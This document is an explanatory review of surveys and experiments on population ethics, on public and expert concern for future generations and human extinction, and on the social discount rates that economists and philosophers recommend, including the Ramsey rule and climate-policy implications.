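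A critical-level theory could also produce some of these answers, but only if it subtracted a very large amount from each life. The smaller civilisation is better than 100,000 people at +50 only if that amount is above about 49.5. Participants were roughly indifferent between the smaller civilisation and 100,000 people at +70, which requires subtracting about 69.7. A theory that subtracts that much implies that adding a very happy person, at +60, makes the world worse.

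Reflection moved answers slightly towards totalism. Averaged over the five dilemmas, it raised them from about 3.4 to 3.9 for happy populations and from about 3.7 to 4.0 for unhappy ones, leaving them near the midpoint. Even participants who thought carefully slightly preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50.

The format of the questions may also explain the shift. They stated each population's average welfare, but participants had to multiply to get the total, so anyone answering quickly had only the averages to compare. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that gut reactions might favour totals if the questions made totals easier to see.

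### Giving people the totals

In *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) asked 115 UK adults to spend a limited budget on the health of two groups over 22 rounds. Health ran from 0, the worst a participant could imagine, to 100, the best. In the last 12 rounds, one of the groups did not yet exist, and participants had to decide whether to create it. They could easily see the population's total health because the screen displayed it alongside the average and minimum.

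The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to total and average welfare. They classified 63.3% as maximising total welfare and 21.5% as maximising average welfare. They also estimated whether each person required newcomers to reach some minimum level of health. Just over half did, including nearly all of the average maximisers. The most common combination, at 39.2%, was maximising total welfare with no minimum.

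This result is far more totalist than those of the American studies, probably partly because of the display. But almost everyone in the experiment also gave up some overall health to help the worse-off group, so few of the "total maximisers" were simply adding up health. The scale had no lives worse than 0, so the experiment didn't test how people would treat suffering. The published percentages are all fractions of 79 people, so the estimates appear to leave out about a third of the sample.

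Another British survey used years of life instead of levels of happiness. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes this unpublished study of 198 people, 69% of whom preferred a population of 2 million living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75 years. The larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. Overcrowding is a poor explanation, because more than 64 million people already live in the United Kingdom. However, once lives reached 150 years, respondents began to favour adding people over making lives even longer. That fits the idea of a minimum standard, with population size mattering more once everyone has reached it.

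### Adding suffering people to raise the average

Study 3d tested averagism in the cases where philosophers find it least acceptable. Some of its 482 participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with one that also had another 1,000 people at a lower positive level. Others compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that also had another 1,000 people at a less severe negative level. To rule out worries about inequality, the researchers specified that the two groups in the larger civilisation would never meet. In the table, 1 is again the averagist answer and 7 the totalist one.

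| People added | New average | New total | Gut | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at +10 | 55 | 110,000 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 at +50 | 75 | 150,000 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 1,000 at +90 | 95 | 190,000 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| 1,000 at −10 | −55 | −110,000 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 at −50 | −75 | −150,000 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| 1,000 at −90 | −95 | −190,000 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

In the last row, the larger civilisation contains everything that is bad about the smaller one, plus 1,000 people close to the worst suffering imaginable. Participants still tended to call it better, even after reflection. A critical-level theory can't explain this either, because an extra life below 0 is always a loss under such a theory.

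Few participants always gave an extreme averagist or totalist answer. Across all conditions, 40% chose 1 and 7% chose 7 when the added people were at +10 or −10. When they were at +90 or −90, 17% chose 1 and 16% chose 7. Caviola and colleagues infer that most people's views mix the two theories. That doesn't quite follow, because a convinced totalist might answer 5 or 6 if "much better" seemed too strong.

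Participants did not endorse the averagist principle when asked about it directly. On average, they said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if those people would be less unhappy than the current average. About 35% of those in the unhappy condition said this after giving averagist answers to the dilemmas. Many had probably not noticed what their choices implied.

One reason may be that the dilemmas asked which of two possible civilisations would be better, not whether adding people to an existing one would be good, so participants may have judged each civilisation as a whole. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people replace this hard question with an easier one, which is how good a single life with the same mixture of experiences would be. A life spent half at −100 and half at −90 is slightly better than one spent entirely at −100. Someone who imagined being born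 into one of the two civilisations would reach the same answer.

People also focus on proportions when they decide whom to save. In an experiment by Bartels, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, although the second option saves more lives. Reflection weakened that preference too.

An anonymous reviewer, whose comments Reinstein summarises, doubts that these studies measure moral intuitions at all. The reviewer suggests that answers might be close to random when researchers force people into a utilitarian framework, but random answers would not rise and fall so regularly with the welfare of the added people. The reviewer also suggests that participants may have given the answers they thought appropriate, which is harder to rule out.

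### Why no theory keeps every intuition

It would be tempting to blame all these conflicts on untrained respondents, but specialists run into a similar problem. Parfit showed that apparently harmless steps lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. One version of the argument begins with 1 billion people at +90:

1. Raise all of them to +91 and add 99 billion people at +1, who live far away. Everyone who already existed is better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this seems to be an improvement.
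2. Keep the same 100 billion people but put all of them at +2. The total rises from 190 billion to 200 billion, the average rises from 1.9 to 2, and inequality disappears. This also seems to be an improvement.

If each world is better than the one before, then a world of 100 billion people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a world of 1 billion very happy people. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the steps or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

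An averagist rejects the first step, because the average falls from 90 to 1.9. So does anyone whose critical level is above about 1. Rejecting the second step means preferring an unequal population to an equal one with a higher total and average, perhaps because nothing can make up for losing the very best lives. A few philosophers accept both steps and give up the assumption that connects them, but they may then judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, which would make it hard to choose sensibly among all three.

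Study 3d suggests many ordinary people would object to the first step, at least when they consider a concrete case. Their gut answers were clearly against adding people at +10 to a population at +100, though no one in that study gained from the addition. When asked in the abstract, they said adding happy people is good even if it lowers the average. Almost all British participants in Allanson and Robson's experiment accepted some loss of overall health to reduce inequality, which suggests the second step would meet less resistance.

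Gustaf Arrhenius proved a more general result in 2000. He considered theories that rank populations by their members' welfare and meet three modest conditions. One is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. He proved that any such theory has at least one of three unattractive implications: the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or sometimes ranking an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. Further surveys can show which implication people mind least, but no theory that meets his conditions avoids all three.

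### What specialists say about the Repugnant Conclusion

No survey of philosophers appears to have asked about population ethics, so the share who accept totalism or the Repugnant Conclusion is unknown. Caviola and colleagues say that moral philosophers tend to reject averagism, and the published arguments support this claim.

The closest thing to a collective expert view is the 2021 statement by Zuber and colleagues that a theory can be adequate even if it entails the Repugnant Conclusion. Its 29 signatories added that the fact that many plausible principles lead to that conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other properties may be decisive. They did not endorse totalism or the conclusion, and they took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable, so a signatory could still count the conclusion against a theory that entails it.

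The signatories include philosophers and economists, but they chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of experts. Some worked for 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy, two organisations with close ties to effective altruism. Their agreement shows that the position has serious support across several theories, but it doesn't show how common the position is.

Several of their reasons apply to the survey results. Some signatories suspect that people imagine themselves in the populations they compare, which would bias them towards small, very happy populations. The same mistake could produce the averagist answers in Studies 3c and 3d. Others point out that people are bad at adding up many small amounts, or that they may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life. If they do picture a bad life, they may dislike the Repugnant Conclusion partly because they imagine a huge population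 of bad lives, which totalism does not recommend.

Another argument is that averagism also has repugnant implications. Suppose that 1 million people with welfare of −50 exist whatever we do. Adding 1,000 people at +90 raises the average only to about −49.9, while adding a billion people at +1 raises it to about +0.9. Averagism therefore implies that it is better to add the billion people, whose lives are barely worth living. Several signatories think that no plausible theory can avoid such results, which would make the Repugnant Conclusion useless for choosing between theories.

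Others doubt the conclusion matters in practice, because the huge population it requires may never be possible. Theories that disagree about it may recommend the same choice in every decision anyone faces. This is less reassuring for people who think the future could contain astronomically many lives.

One reply to the argument from impossibility proofs is that a proof shows only that a set of claims can't all be true, not which one is false. If someone is more confident that the Repugnant Conclusion is false than that both steps of Parfit's argument are improvements, they can reasonably reject a step. Parfit spent much of his career looking for a theory that avoided the conclusion. Late in life, he called part of his earlier reasoning a mistake, saying that an implausible conclusion isn't enough to justify rejecting a strong argument. Zuber and colleagues cite this in support of their view,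 but admit that he might never have agreed with them.

These experiments have not yet tested whether the public accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. The least happy of the large populations in Study 3c was at +50, well above a life barely worth living. Caviola and colleagues expect that people would also reject an enormous population at +1, and their results make this likely, but participants never saw the argument that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Bruers, in the reviews that Reinstein summarises, proposes asking people to compare two populations, then adding a third option and explaining the repugnant or sadistic conclusions that follow. This would show whether people keep their original preference once they know what it implies.

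## Measuring concern for people in the far future and for human survival

Researchers have measured concern for people in the far future in three main ways. Some ask whether people agree with a general statement, such as that future people matter as much as people alive today. Others ask how much people care about those who will live in 100 years, 1,000 years and so on. A few make people divide a fixed amount of concern between present and future people, or choose which group to help. Americans look strongly longtermist when they respond to general statements, but much less so when they have to choose between present and future people.

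### Agreeing that future people matter

*The long term future an attitude survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports research for MacAskill's book on longtermism. In the survey, 403 college-educated Americans rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.79 for "People in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today" and 6.03 for the statement that we should do more to help future generations.

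However, respondents had just read a passage arguing for these claims, and readers of the post objected that the survey only showed what people think right after reading a case for longtermism. They also pointed out that people tend to agree with any statement that sounds kind, and may agree with its opposite too. The survey's author accepted that the averages might be too high but expected the ranking of the items to be reliable.

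*The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) found even higher agreement without giving participants a persuasive passage. Among about 400 Americans, agreement with its seven statements averaged 5.97 out of 7. But someone who cares only about their grandchildren could accept one of those statements, "It is important to consider the long-term consequences of our actions and decisions". Most participants said they had about 100 years in mind when nobody specified a date.

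The researchers started with 28 statements and kept the seven most closely related to the rest. This removed all the reversed statements, such as "It doesn't matter if future people come into being or not". A scale without reversed statements can't distinguish a longtermist from someone who agrees with everything. In an earlier study with 17 statements, the 52 people who called themselves longtermists averaged 5.85, only slightly higher than the average of 5.57 for everyone else.

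Responses to general statements show that few Americans openly deny that future people matter, but they can't show how far into the future this concern extends or what people would give up for it.

### Rating concern at increasing distances

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) added dates to the seven statements. In their first main study, 903 Americans responded to each statement for people living 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years from now, one date at a time. Distance made no real difference to first answers, which averaged 6.10 among people who started with 100 years and 6.05 among those who started with 10,000. But people who started with 100 years lowered their ratings at each later date, reaching 5.52 for 10,000 years, while those who started with 10,000 years stayed at about 6 throughout.

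The researchers then showed four dates side by side, from 1,000 to 1 million years away, each with a slider from 0 to 100. This time agreement fell clearly with distance, so people seem to discount the far future mainly when they compare it with a nearer date. The format may encourage people to give different answers, since four identical sliders suggest that they should distinguish between the dates. But real decisions about the far future also involve comparison, so these answers may be the better guide to those decisions.

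Some of the fall may reflect doubts about whether we can influence the long-term future, since one of the seven statements is that we can steer it onto a better course. In the Forum survey, the claim that there are meaningful ways to affect things a thousand years from now received an average rating of 5.44, compared with 4.34 for a million years.

Between 17% and 23% of participants in each sample gave high ratings at every date, a pattern Syropoulos and colleagues call "impartial intergenerational beneficence". These people cared more about their legacy and were more willing to help strangers, but they were no more willing to harm some people for the greater good. General concern for future people seems to vary little with politics. According to The Conversation (2026), most Americans of any political affiliation say they care about people living centuries from now.

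The label "impartial" is too strong, though. In one study, participants also rated their moral concern for various beings from 0 (none) to 3 (the highest), with 2 meaning moderate concern. The impartial group's average was only 1.51 for future generations, compared with 1.81 for four present-day outsiders, including a murderer.

Another approach is to count generations. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, started from a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy, that people should consider how a decision will affect the seventh generation to come. They asked 603 Americans how many future generations, of 25 years each, we should have in mind when making collective decisions. The impartial group answered about 19 on average, and everyone else about 9.

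In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) asked a similar question and got an average answer of 17 from 499 Americans. They accepted only answers from 0 to 50, which may have made large numbers seem normal. The earlier question may also have encouraged high answers, because it opened with a statement that protecting future generations is a universal value. The true figure could be well below both results.

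In the same survey, participants placed the present generation and each of the next 50 inside or outside their moral circle. On average, their concern extended 28 generations, or about 700 years. But the standard deviation was 21 generations, close to the maximum of about 25 that is possible with this average on a scale from 0 to 50. Many answers must therefore have been near one end or the other, and the average may describe very few Americans. Some people's concern apparently stopped within a few generations, while others' lasted to the end of the list and perhaps beyond.

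A separate sample guessed that other Americans' concern would end after only 21 generations. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in eight studies with 6,464 participants. Americans of both parties supported institutions to protect future generations but greatly underestimated their peers' support. Law, Young and Syropoulos argue that people who think others care less are unlikely to be faking concern to conform. That is reasonable, but the same gap would appear if people wanted to look more caring than average.

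### Dividing concern between present and future people

Syropoulos and colleagues also asked 791 participants to each divide 100 points of moral concern among 12 groups and things, including family, strangers, animals and two sets of future people. An equal split would have given the two sets of future people about 17 points together. Participants in the impartial group gave them 8.4 points, and everyone else gave them 4.3. The four closest groups, such as immediate family, received 61 points from the impartial group and 70 from everyone else.

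In a supplementary study, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues had participants divide 100 points among present and future generations. The points given to each generation fell almost to zero after about 50 generations, or 1,250 years. Yet when people were asked only whether they agreed with longtermist statements, their agreement averaged more than 5.5 out of 7 even for people living 10,000 years from now. The same person could give both answers if they think people in the year 12,000 matter but would put almost everyone else first.

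Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary* describes a different forced choice, on a scale from "working to reduce present day injustices" to improving the long-term future. People leaned towards the present if they gave priority to those alive now or doubted that we can influence the far future. A choice of this kind shows which cause people put first, but not which of these reasons moved them. When people choose between numbers of lives saved now and later, their answers also depend on the rate at which they discount the future.

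### Whether extinction is much worse than near-extinction

Concern for human survival is partly concern for future people, since extinction would prevent them all from existing. But it would also kill everyone alive. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, separated these two losses with a thought experiment adapted from Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes:

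- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- C: a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone

Most people ranked A best and C worst, and the researchers then asked them whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. In a world of 8 billion people, B kills 6.4 billion and C kills 1.6 billion more. Someone who counts deaths should therefore find the first difference four times as large, while someone who thinks the main loss is humanity's entire future should find the second larger, because only C rules out recovery. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

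They also tested four other versions. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. The fourth said that humanity would reach a future without war, crime or sadness in A, and would also reach it in B after recovering. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked A best and C worst.

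| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims unless something draws their attention to the long-term consequences. The reminder more than doubled the share in both public samples, which supports this conclusion. The zebra result is more ambiguous, because people may feel less for dead zebras, as the researchers suggest, or may simply be used to thinking of an animal species as worth preserving.

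The jump in the version with a very good future is harder to interpret, because that version changed several things at once. It guaranteed that humanity would recover from B, whereas the basic version left this open. A participant who expected the loss of 80% of humanity to destroy civilisation for good would see much less difference between B and C. The new description of C also said that all human knowledge and culture would disappear forever. So we can't assume that all of the 77% thought it bad that happy future people would never exist, since some may have been responding to the loss of culture.

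Other evidence suggests that people do value human survival for reasons besides welfare. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small population that lasts a long time, such as 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that lasts less long. This fits Caviola and colleagues' earlier suggestion that some people want humanity to continue whether or not this adds to total welfare.

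The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, which was 17% of the British participants who saw the basic version and 34% of the Oxford students. The column for people focused on existential risk is based on only 65 answers, from people who had named it as their most important cause. Their answers suggest that the task measures something that motivates such people, but don't show what experts in general believe.

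### Extinction prevention among other priorities

In another of Schubert and colleagues' studies, 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants said the same in two American samples and one Chinese sample. They offered "neither good nor bad" as an answer, and between a fifth and just over a quarter of participants chose it.

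When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 63% agreed. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction prevention came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

The average rank hides sharp disagreement about extinction prevention. Its rankings had a standard deviation of 2.7 places, the largest of the eight and more than the 2.3 that random ranking would produce. Many people must have ranked it at or near the top, and many others at or near the bottom.

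The 185 Americans also estimated the chance of human extinction within 100 years and said how high it would have to be for prevention to become the top priority. The median estimate was 5%, and the median threshold was 30%. About 71% set a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that they did not think prevention should be the top priority. Since 63% had agreed that it should be, at least a third of the sample must have contradicted themselves. Agreement with a strong statement about extinction therefore seems to be weak evidence of people's priorities.

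Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing priorities. In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which made the stakes of extinction more obvious and lowered the median requirement from 20% to 9.5%. In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Neither method changed how participants ranked extinction prevention against current problems, and the researchers suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed.

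Their own control groups cast doubt on this. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current problem) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction prevention), the first experiment's control group averaged +0.54 and the second's averaged −0.68. Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website, two months apart. But the questions before the scale were different, and the first group had just imagined a risk that would kill everyone. People's priorities may not follow from their probability estimates, but those priorities don't seem fixed.

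### What people will give up

Respondents to the Forum survey rated their willingness to pay 5 percentage points more in tax to benefit future generations, with no benefit to the current one. The average was 4.25, just above the midpoint and far below the 6.03 for doing more in general. This is still surprisingly high support for such a large tax, though nobody had to pay it and the persuasive passage may have raised the ratings.

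People support spending more when the money isn't obviously theirs. The median participant in Coleman and colleagues' first American sample wanted humanity to spend 11% of global income on reducing extinction risk, compared with the 2% they thought it spends now. In the 2023 study that produced the seven-statement scale, the average answer was about 20%, and people who agreed more with longtermist statements did not want to spend significantly more.

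Syropoulos and colleagues came closest to measuring a real sacrifice. They gave 1,197 participants the tedious task of searching pages of two-digit numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each page completed accurately earned 10 to 30 cents for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that aims to protect future generations. Participants could stop after any page and could complete up to 12. The impartial group completed 3.3 pages on average, and everyone else completed 2.1. Stated concern predicted effort but explained only about 4% of the variation in it.

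Most people therefore did very little for the far future, but this may be because the task was dull. The study had no comparison group working for a charity that helps people alive today. If such a group also stopped after two or three pages, the result would reflect people's patience with number searches more than their concern for future generations.

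## Discount rates chosen by economists, philosophers and the public

Governments use a social discount rate to weigh costs today against benefits decades away, and small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. A loss of $1 million in 200 years is valued at about $137,000 today at a rate of 1% a year, but only about $390 at 4%. At the higher rate, spending $400 now to prevent that loss would fail a cost-benefit test.

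An economist who recommends a 4% discount rate may care about future people as much as one who recommends 1%, but expect them to be much richer than we are and so to benefit less from extra money.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually separate these two reasons with the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a paper on saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

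Here r is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Someone with twice as much to spend gets half as much welfare from an extra dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

The rule follows in three steps:

1. When each person consumes C, an extra dollar adds welfare in proportion to C^(−η).
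2. If consumption grows at rate g, it will be e^(gt) times today's level after t years. An extra dollar will then add only e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would today.
3. Pure time preference reduces the weight of that welfare by a further factor of e^(−δt). Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which is the same as discounting the dollar at a constant rate of δ + ηg.

If δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and g is 2%, the rate is 2.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from the expectation that our descendants will be richer. The same reasoning would favour giving a dollar to a poor person over a rich one today. If people got poorer over time, g would be negative and this part of the formula would lower the rate.

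Only δ, the rate of pure time preference, discounts welfare itself. With δ at 1%, a life in 500 years counts for about 1/145 of a life now. Even at 0.1%, a life in 10,000 years counts for only about 1/22,000. Researchers therefore have to ask economists about δ, not just the overall discount rate r, to learn whether they accept the longtermist premise that timing doesn't matter.

### One number from 2,160 economists

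The American economist Martin Weitzman pioneered surveys on this subject. For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), he asked 2,160 economists what interest rate, after inflation, to use when weighing the costs and benefits of slowing climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4% and a median of 3%, according to *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018).

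Weitzman's main finding was that this disagreement makes the effective rate fall over time, even if every economist favours a constant one. Suppose half of them favour 1% and half favour 7%, and a government gives both groups equal weight. For a loss next year, the combined rate is close to the average of 4%. But for a loss of $1 million in 200 years, the 1% group's value today is about $137,000, and the 7% group's is little more than $1. The average is about $68,000, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.35%. As *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains, people with high rates have almost no interest in the distant future, so those with low rates determine its value.

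Whether such averaging makes sense depends on what each economist meant by their number, which can't be determined from the answers to Weitzman's question. One economist might answer 2% because they expect 2% growth, set η at 1 and think that all generations count equally. Another might give the same answer but disagree that all generations count equally, because they expect no growth and have a pure time preference of 2%, so that a life in 100 years counts for about a seventh of a life now. A third might ignore the Ramsey rule and report the interest rate on government bonds.

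Drupp and colleagues cite research showing that the right way to weight conflicting answers about discount rates depends on whether they are forecasts or value judgments. Combining forecasts is a way of handling uncertainty, but combining value judgments requires someone to decide whose values should count.

### Asking economists about each part

Drupp and colleagues therefore asked about each component separately. In 2014 they contacted 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They analysed replies from 197, of whom 185 gave numbers. They had asked for averages over more than 100 years, for a global public project that would affect several generations.

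| Quantity | Mean | Median | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.10% | 0.50% | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| Loss of value as consumption rises (η) | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.70% | 1.60% | 2% | −2% to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.38% | 2% | 2% | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.27% | 2% | 2% | 0% to 10% |

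The economists came close to agreeing on the overall discount rate. About 77% would accept 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer would accept the rates from the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus that had dominated the debate about climate change. Stern's 1.4%, from his review for the British government, was acceptable to 58% of respondents, and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

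Respondents agreed much less about δ. About 38% put it between 0% and 0.1%, but others gave far higher figures, which pulled the mean up to 1.10%. At the most common answer, 0%, a life 500 years from now counts as much as a life today. It counts for about 1/12 as much at the median and about 1/237 at the mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported "a broad consensus" for a zero or near-zero δ, which Drupp and colleagues could not confirm.

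Non-response may also have made economists look more patient than they are. Those who answered the first email gave an average δ of 0.73%, compared with 1.27% for those who needed a reminder. Drupp and colleagues later contacted some of the economists who had never replied, and the 12 who then gave a figure for δ had a median of 1%. The researchers found no significant bias in the recommended discount rates, but 12 answers are too few to show whether the δ figures are biased.

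The economists' recommended rates often differed from the rates implied by the Ramsey rule. Applying the rule to each economist's own figures gives a mean of 3.48%, more than a percentage point above the mean recommended rate, and the two rates matched for only 36 people. Many had good reasons for departing from the rule. Some wanted a lower rate because growth is uncertain and a prudent society saves more when the future might turn out badly, and others because they expected nature to become scarcer and therefore more valuable. A smaller group recommended a higher rate than the rule implied, often because they thought public projects should earn as much as the money could earn elsewhere.

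They also disagreed about how far ethics should determine the rate. On average, they gave 62% of the weight to justice towards future generations and 38% to forecasts of returns on financial assets. Drupp and colleagues estimate that someone who relied only on those forecasts would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than someone who relied only on justice.

### Philosophers reach the same rate by another route

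Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had published on discounting. Twenty-nine replied, but only 15 gave any numbers, and each numerical question got 10 to 14 answers.

The philosophers' recommended rates averaged 2.27%, the same as the economists', and all but one of those who gave a range would accept 2%. But their median δ was 0.075%, compared with 0.5% for economists, a statistically significant difference despite the tiny sample. Their median η was higher, at 1.25 compared with 1, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

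With 2% growth, these differences nearly cancel. The philosophers' medians give a rate of about 2.6% (0.075% + 1.25 × 2%) and the economists' give 2.5% (0.5% + 1 × 2%). Nesje and colleagues entered both pairs of medians into an updated version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. For 2020, it was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. In both cases, the best policy kept warming to about 1.4°C in 2100.

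However, this agreement depends on consumption growth. Without it, the philosophers' rate would be 0.075% and the economists' 0.5%. The two professions also disagree when the question is about lives instead of money. At the philosophers' median δ, a life 500 years from now has about 69% of the weight of a present life, compared with 8% at the economists' median. The two professions could therefore agree on a carbon tax and still disagree sharply about how much to spend on preventing extinction.

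The agreement between philosophers and economists is more secure than the dollar figures. No philosopher held the median pair of values. When Nesje and colleagues ran the model separately for each expert and took the median result, the social cost of carbon fell to $112 for philosophers and $130 for economists, and warming reached 1.8°C. Both results imply a much weaker policy.

Nearly half the philosophers who replied gave comments but no numbers. Many disliked reducing justice between generations to a few parameters, so the apparent consensus leaves out some of the method's strongest critics. Those who gave numbers also disagreed with one another. One wrote that time "has no moral significance in itself", while another thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people close to us.

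Studies that estimate the social cost of carbon tend to use a higher δ than the experts recommend. *Meta-emulation* (2025) replaces the values in those studies with the ones from Drupp and colleagues' survey, which raises the median estimate by $21 per ton of carbon.

### How many future lives equal one life today

Some economists defend a positive δ by arguing that governments should respect the public's preferences. The best-known evidence about those preferences comes from *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), which surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. Respondents chose between two equally expensive pollution programmes. In one version, the first would save 100 lives now and the second 200 lives in 25 years. The researchers varied the number of future lives to find the point at which people would switch.

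The table shows how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today. The last column gives the number implied by a δ of 0.5%, the economists' median.

| Years from now | Lives equal to one today | Implied yearly rate | Lives equal to one today if δ is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% | 1.05 |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% | 1.28 |
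| 100 | 45 | 3.8% | 1.65 |

Respondents discounted heavily over the first few years and then much more slowly. At a constant rate of 16.8% a year, one life today would equal about 20 million lives in a century, but the median respondent equated it with only 45.

Respondents also disagreed sharply, which the medians do not show. 47% chose to save 100 people now rather than 7,000 people in 100 years. About 10% chose to save people in the future even when that meant saving fewer, and some of them mentioned a responsibility to later generations.

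The figure of 45 reflects more than the public's view of what a future life is worth. In one of the surveys, Cropper and colleagues asked respondents who always chose the present programme why they did so. About 31% said technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future is uncertain. Someone who thinks all lives matter equally could give either answer. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which sounds more like genuine time preference.

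Self-interest may also have influenced these answers. Older respondents discounted future lives more, and so did those with children at home when the benefit was at least 25 years away, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children during childhood. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes caring less about one's own future welfare from caring less about the welfare of other people who will live later. A programme that starts saving lives in five years involves both, since the respondent might be among those saved, but almost everyone who benefits after 100 years will be someone else.

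Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, tested how much people's stated preferences between present and future generations depend on how the question is asked. He gave 401 respondents different versions of the question, some of which prompted them to think about considerations such as uncertainty, while others avoided doing so. The answers varied widely, and in many versions respondents showed no preference for present generations over future ones.

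This makes the figure of 45 lives an unreliable measure of pure time preference, but it doesn't prove that the public's δ is zero. A question that removes uncertainty may also make equal treatment look like the only decent answer. Similarly, people readily agree that future generations matter, but give them few points when they have a limited number to allocate. To isolate δ, researchers could tell respondents that both programmes will work and that no other cure will appear, then vary the number of lives. They would also have to check that respondents believed this.

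### Should later welfare count for less?

Ramsey himself thought δ should be zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had argued that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. In 1992, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen imagined a 21-year-old who learns they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. With δ at 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 700 million deaths today.

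Parfit accepted that a later benefit can matter less because it is less likely to happen or because its recipients will be richer. But he thought these reasons should be counted separately, since neither grows stronger by a fixed percentage every year.

Many economists reply that setting δ to zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. Suppose a project would reduce their welfare by 1,000 units and add one unit in every later year. If δ is zero, the project is worth doing as long as humanity lasts more than 1,000 years. If δ is 1%, the benefits are worth only 100 units today even if they continue forever, so the project is not worth doing. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that morality could not require such sacrifices and that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight. Partha Dasgupta made a related criticism of Stern's review, which used a δ of 0.1% and an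 η of 1. In a simple model where capital earns 4% a year, those values imply that people should save 97.5% of their income.

A higher η removes much of this problem. Setting η at 2 in the same model halves the saving rate to about 49%, because making rich descendants even richer then counts for less. Of the ten philosophers who gave Nesje and colleagues both values, three chose a δ of zero and an η of 2. A higher η does not help if future people will be no richer than we are, since it then has no effect on the discount rate.

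Parfit answered that if a sacrifice is too great to demand, we should say so directly. A limit on what people must give up is a claim about duty, and it doesn't make later welfare less valuable. A discount rate also gives less weight to harms that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice, and the appeal to excessive sacrifice can't justify that. His answer seems right to the extent that the dispute is about which outcome is better. But a government choosing a discount rate has to decide what to do, and it may use a positive δ as a crude way to limit the burden on its citizens.

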